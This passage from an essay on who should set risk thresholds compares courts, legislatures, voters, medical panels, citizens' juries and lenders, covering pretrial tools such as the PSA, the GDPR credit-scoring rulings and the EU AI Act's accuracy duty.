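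| Courts | The facts of each case | Higher courts and, in many American states, voters | Judges use different thresholds, and get more blame for releases than for detentions |
| Legislatures | Public priorities and budgets | Voters | They react to notorious crimes or use words too vague to give a threshold |
| Voters | Their own values | Nobody | They get one yes-or-no vote on a complicated law |
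| Lenders | Their own profits and losses | Owners and regulators | They leave out the borrower's gains and losses |
| Panels of affected people | What jail, crime or a refusal of credit is like | Nobody, unless they have a formal role | They may be unrepresentative, and officials may ignore them |

Most of these decision-makers suffer more from one error than from the other. Judges get blamed for crimes by people they release, and a lender loses money on a default but may never hear again from a good applicant it refused. Expertise doesn't correct this imbalance, so the people harmed by the other error also need some influence over the rule.

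### Developers and their defaults

Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee's *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) examined the PSA in San Francisco under an older framework that its sponsors have since replaced. Under that framework, a murder charge automatically led to a recommendation against release, and counties could add automatic exclusions of their own. Faddoul and colleagues objected that these exclusions bring back the human intuitions that a risk tool is supposed to test. They would have preferred the tool to report only the risk and leave any exceptions to the judge.

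That would leave the judge, rather than the developer, to decide which charges matter most. But an exclusion is easier to find and challenge in a written rule than when a judge applies it privately.

Faddoul and colleagues also proposed a model that makes a prediction only when its confidence is high enough and passes other cases to the judge. In their illustration, the model makes no prediction for defendants under 33 who have missed one hearing, because similar people's records are too mixed. Someone still has to choose the error rates at which the model labels a person "high risk" or "very low risk". As Faddoul and colleagues recognise, this choice determines how many well-intentioned defendants society is willing to jail to reduce missed hearings and crime.

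One of Faddoul and colleagues' own criticisms of the PSA shows how easily a value judgement can slip into a technical comparison. In data from Kentucky, 14.8% of defendants missed a hearing, so a rule that released everybody would be right about 85% of the time. They say this rule would vastly outperform the PSA. But accuracy treats jailing someone who would have attended as exactly as bad as releasing someone who misses a hearing. Releasing all these defendants may well be the best policy, but the reason would be that jail does much more harm than a missed hearing.

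Developers can help most by publishing how often each score is followed by the outcome it predicts. In the same data, 26% of defendants with a failure-to-appear score of 5 missed a hearing, as did 32% of those with a 6. With these figures, a county board can debate whether a 32% chance of a missed hearing justifies jail, which it can't do if it is told only that the risk is "high".

### How a local team fills in a PSA matrix

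The PSA's sponsors leave part of the choice to a local policy team. According to APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework*, the team must first look up who is eligible for detention under the state's constitution, statutes and court rules, and it can't use PSA scores to go beyond those limits. It then maps each decision in a case, from a police officer's first contact with a person to the conditions of release, and considers where the PSA should inform those decisions.

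This first step can reveal basic misunderstandings. Elizabeth Trosch, the chief district court judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, recalls in the guide that many of the people involved, including a lot of judges, did not fully know the state's pretrial release laws and had come to assume that detention was normal.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research recommends that the team include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, pretrial staff, jail staff, court administrators, police officers and victim services staff. The whole team can write the matrix, or a smaller group can write it and bring it to the full team for approval. The procedure has five main steps:

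1. The team learns the relevant law and research, and lists the services available to people on release.
2. A few members may prepare a draft from sample matrices. APPR offers one sample for places with moderate resources and another for places with fewer.
3. For each combination of scores, the team chooses the level of release it would want for a typical person. Without local data, it can start with national results, in which people with the lowest score on both scales succeeded about 90% of the time.
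4. The team decides which conditions belong to each level, and whether to add guidance for unusual cases or certain charges.
5. Once the court is using the matrix, the team meets regularly to compare it with local results and revise it.

The advice on revision is that the team should reconsider how much supervision the matrix calls for if the county gains or loses pretrial staff. If most people at a given level succeed, the team should ask whether lighter conditions would work as well. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* adds that the team should reach key decisions by consensus, write them down and review the policy every year. A separate check of how well the county is following the procedure should take place before the PSA goes into use, six months later, and then every 6 to 12 months. The people who do this check should rely on minutes and other documents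 instead of memory, and they may include someone who doubts the tool.

This procedure is good for getting agencies to agree and for correcting a matrix that doesn't work, but it is weaker for settling values. A defence lawyer can speak for defendants, but the list of recommended members includes nobody who has been in jail awaiting trial. Victim services staff likewise stand in for victims. Consensus can also favour the existing practice, because one agency can block a change the others want.

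The team can also finish every step without saying how many unnecessary restrictions it would accept to prevent one missed hearing or crime. The conditions it chooses for each pair of scores imply that trade-off. A team could test its draft by calculating the implied ratio, as in the earlier calculations for Virginia's matrix. If the ratio surprises members, they should change either the matrix or their stated reasons.

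### Expert panels in medicine

Doctors have used explicit thresholds for decades. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* traces the formal approach to two papers by Pauker and Kassirer, in 1975 and 1980, that derived thresholds from patients' expected welfare. Panels of specialists now often choose a threshold and publish it as a guideline. The breast cancer threshold mentioned earlier, a five-year risk of 1.66%, comes from the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2009 guideline on preventive drugs.

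That figure began as an entry requirement for a large trial of the drug tamoxifen in the 1990s. It was roughly the average risk of a 60-year-old American woman. A trial's entry requirement doesn't have to mark the point at which the benefits start to exceed the harms. Tamoxifen roughly halved the number of invasive breast cancers in the trial. At a risk of 1.66%, about 120 women would therefore have to take it for five years to prevent one cancer, compared with about 67 at a risk of 3%. The US Preventive Services Task Force later named 3% as the level above which women were more likely to benefit on balance.

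Panels can also disagree when they have much the same evidence. In 2013 the two main American heart associations recommended cholesterol-lowering statins for people with a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of at least 7.5%. In 2014 NICE, the body that issues guidance for the health service in England, lowered its threshold from 20% to 10%. The two guidelines used different risk calculators, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But a panel that also considers the cost to a public health service could reasonably choose a different threshold from one that considers only patients.

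NICE has a better procedure for setting thresholds than most courts or lenders. It includes lay members as well as specialists on its committees, publishes its reasoning and invites comments on drafts. Panel members can still give too much weight to their own specialty, or have financial ties to companies that sell the treatments they assess.

Patients have a further safeguard because they can refuse treatment. A woman with a 2% risk who worries more about side effects than about cancer can turn down the drug, so a panel's threshold can serve as advice. Defendants can't refuse detention, so a threshold for detention needs approval from somebody with public authority.

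### Judges and legislatures

Judges have that authority, and they know things about a case that no general rule could include. They are therefore well suited to decide whether a rule fits a particular defendant, but less suited to choose the rule one case at a time. The 26 judges in Monahan and Silver's study chose very different thresholds, and two defendants with the same risk should not be treated differently because they had different judges. Higher courts could reduce the variation, but they usually review whether a judge followed the law, and the law does not specify a numerical threshold.

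A legislature could set a numerical threshold. It has the strongest claim to choose between liberty and safety for the public, since voters can remove its members, and it can pay for better supervision or more jail places. In practice, legislatures have preferred to list charges and use words such as "substantial" risk. A law against releasing dangerous people is easier for a politician to support than a 20% threshold, which means admitting that four out of five people at that risk would not commit the crime.

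Lists of charges also tend to grow. Virginia's lawmakers expanded their presumptions against bail ten times before repealing them all. A legislature that sets the costs or the maximum detention allowed should therefore require regular evidence on the results and set a date to vote on the rule again.

### Two public votes on bail

In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with decisions based on risk, using a tool that would have sorted most arrested people into low, medium and high risk. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, gathered signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law.

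This result is weak evidence of how Californians weigh the two errors. Human Rights Watch also opposed the law, because it distrusted risk tools and feared that judges would have too much power to detain people. Other opponents feared that too many people would go free. People could therefore vote no whether they thought the thresholds would be too low or too high. The law also did not give a percentage for "high" risk, so voters had no threshold to judge.

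The vote also didn't get rid of risk tools. Faddoul and colleagues cite a survey showing that 42 of the 46 California counties with pretrial services already used one in 2015. The vote preserved cash bail, but a few months later the state's Supreme Court ruled that judges may not keep people in jail solely because they can't afford to pay.

Texas voters decided a narrower question in November 2025, when about three in five approved the amendment described earlier. It requires judges to deny bail in some serious felony cases. Prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof for danger ("clear and convincing evidence") than for deliberate flight ("preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not).

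The voters thus approved a rule about how sure a judge must be, which is the kind of judgement Rudner described. Like the federal standard in *Salerno*, the rule does not specify how high the risk must be. Texas voters could not set that level themselves because they could only accept or reject the legislature's wording.

A referendum can give a bail law democratic authority, but it is a poor way to choose risk thresholds unless the ballot states them and voters have had time to learn what they mean.

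### Panels of affected people

A citizens' jury gives a small group of people time to hear from experts, ask questions and discuss an issue before giving a verdict. In 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days comparing more accurate automated decision systems that couldn't explain their results with less accurate ones that could.

Most jurors put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. They cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice, where a person might want to challenge the result or do better next time. The juries show that ordinary people can weigh technical trade-offs and reach different answers in different contexts. But the jurors weighed accuracy against explanation, so their answers don't establish how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

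A jury on bail would need to see how many people each threshold would detain, for how long, and which crimes the detention would prevent. It should include people who have been in jail and people who have been victims of crime. The two groups gave similar answers in Stevenson and Mayson's survey, but discussion could bring out reasons and facts that a survey misses.

Faddoul and colleagues asked two people with past convictions what information would help predict whether someone would return to court or reoffend. Two people can't represent defendants in general, but nearly everything they suggested was missing from the PSA, including the quality of a person's relationships and the length of the possible sentence. The interviews also gave a practical reason to separate fleeing from missing a hearing, because someone who is homeless and has no phone or calendar may need only a reminder and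 a bus ticket to get to court.

The main danger is that officials hold a panel for show and then do what they had already planned. A county can reduce this danger by promising in advance to publish the panel's advice and to explain any departure from it.

### Lenders and the limits of private choice

A lender has a better claim than a court to choose its own threshold, because it is risking its own money and a refused applicant can try elsewhere. The second reason is weaker if most lenders rely on the same credit bureau, because a person with a low score may then be refused everywhere. Each lender can also blame the bureau for the refusal, while the bureau can say it only supplied the score.

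The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows some of them, for instance when a contract makes them necessary, but people can then ask for human review and contest the result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how this applies to credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from Schufa, the German credit bureau, and Schufa argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how the bureau had calculated the score and the bureau would not have to explain it.

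The ruling does not prohibit any particular threshold. If a bank treats the score as only one modest factor among many, the bureau may not be making a decision as the ruling defines it.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the person was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

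Suppose a lender with a 5% threshold refuses the woman from the earlier example, whose predicted risk was 8%, and tells her it would have approved her if her debts had been $3,000 lower. She can check whether the lender recorded her debts correctly, and she knows what to change. But she still doesn't know why the lender chose 5% instead of 10%, so the explanation helps her contest the facts about her more than the value judgment behind the threshold.

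### The AI Act's accuracy duty

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone uses them. It classes AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with some systems that assess the risk of reoffending. High-risk systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act does not specify that level.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) show in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* why this requirement is not purely technical. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to choose how to measure performance, how to balance different measures, which data to test on and what result is good enough. For instance, one skin cancer app's claimed accuracy of 99.8% is not very informative on its own because melanoma is so rare.

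The Act requires providers to list their measures, justify them and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. Most providers can assess their own compliance. European standards bodies are writing more detailed guidance, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to focus on procedure and leave the value judgements to providers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies.

Even strict enforcement of the accuracy duty would leave much of the decision to the lender. The duty concerns whether a model is good enough to use, not the predicted risk at which a bank should refuse a loan. Two banks could buy the same compliant model, and one could refuse loans above a predicted risk of 5% while the other refused them above 15%. The provider would have to document the model's accuracy, but each bank would choose its own threshold.

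These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly bought time. Since February 2025, the Act has already banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

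### What a published rule should record

No decision-maker in the table has both the knowledge and the authority to set the rule alone. For bail, it would be sensible for statisticians to estimate the risks, a legislature or elected county board to decide how much weight each kind of error gets after hearing from affected people, and judges to decide whether the resulting rule fits each case. A lender could choose its own weights within the law, with a regulator checking for harms the lender leaves out.

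Rudner argued that objectivity requires people to be precise about the value judgements they make, and this applies to whoever sets the rule. A court or lender can make its judgements precise by publishing a short record of its rule. The example uses the invented costs from earlier sections.

| Entry | Example for bail | What someone could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A new assault or theft during the period of detention, with a separate prediction for each | Whether arrests are a good measure of these crimes |
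| Costs | Detention 20, assault 100, theft 50 | Whether a theft is really half as bad as an assault |
| Thresholds by context | 0.20 for assault and 0.40 for theft | Whether the thresholds follow from the costs |
| Reasons | The harm to a detainee counts in full, because the court has not convicted them | Whether public expense and harm to families also count |
| Author | The county board, after advice from a named panel | Whether the board had the authority, and who was missing from the panel |
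| Review date | In 12 months, or earlier if the model or the usual length of detention changes | Whether the results still support the rule |

The record should also state the consequences in ordinary language. For example, four out of five people detained at the threshold for assault would not have committed an assault. Someone who finds this unacceptable can then say which cost they would change, and anyone can calculate the new threshold.

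A lender that publishes its exact rule may help applicants who lie about their income and show competitors how it sets its prices. It could instead give the full record to a regulator and publish only the outcome, the reasons and the approximate thresholds. A court has a weaker case for secrecy, since a defendant can't easily change their criminal record to get a better score, and the state owes people an explanation when it jails them.
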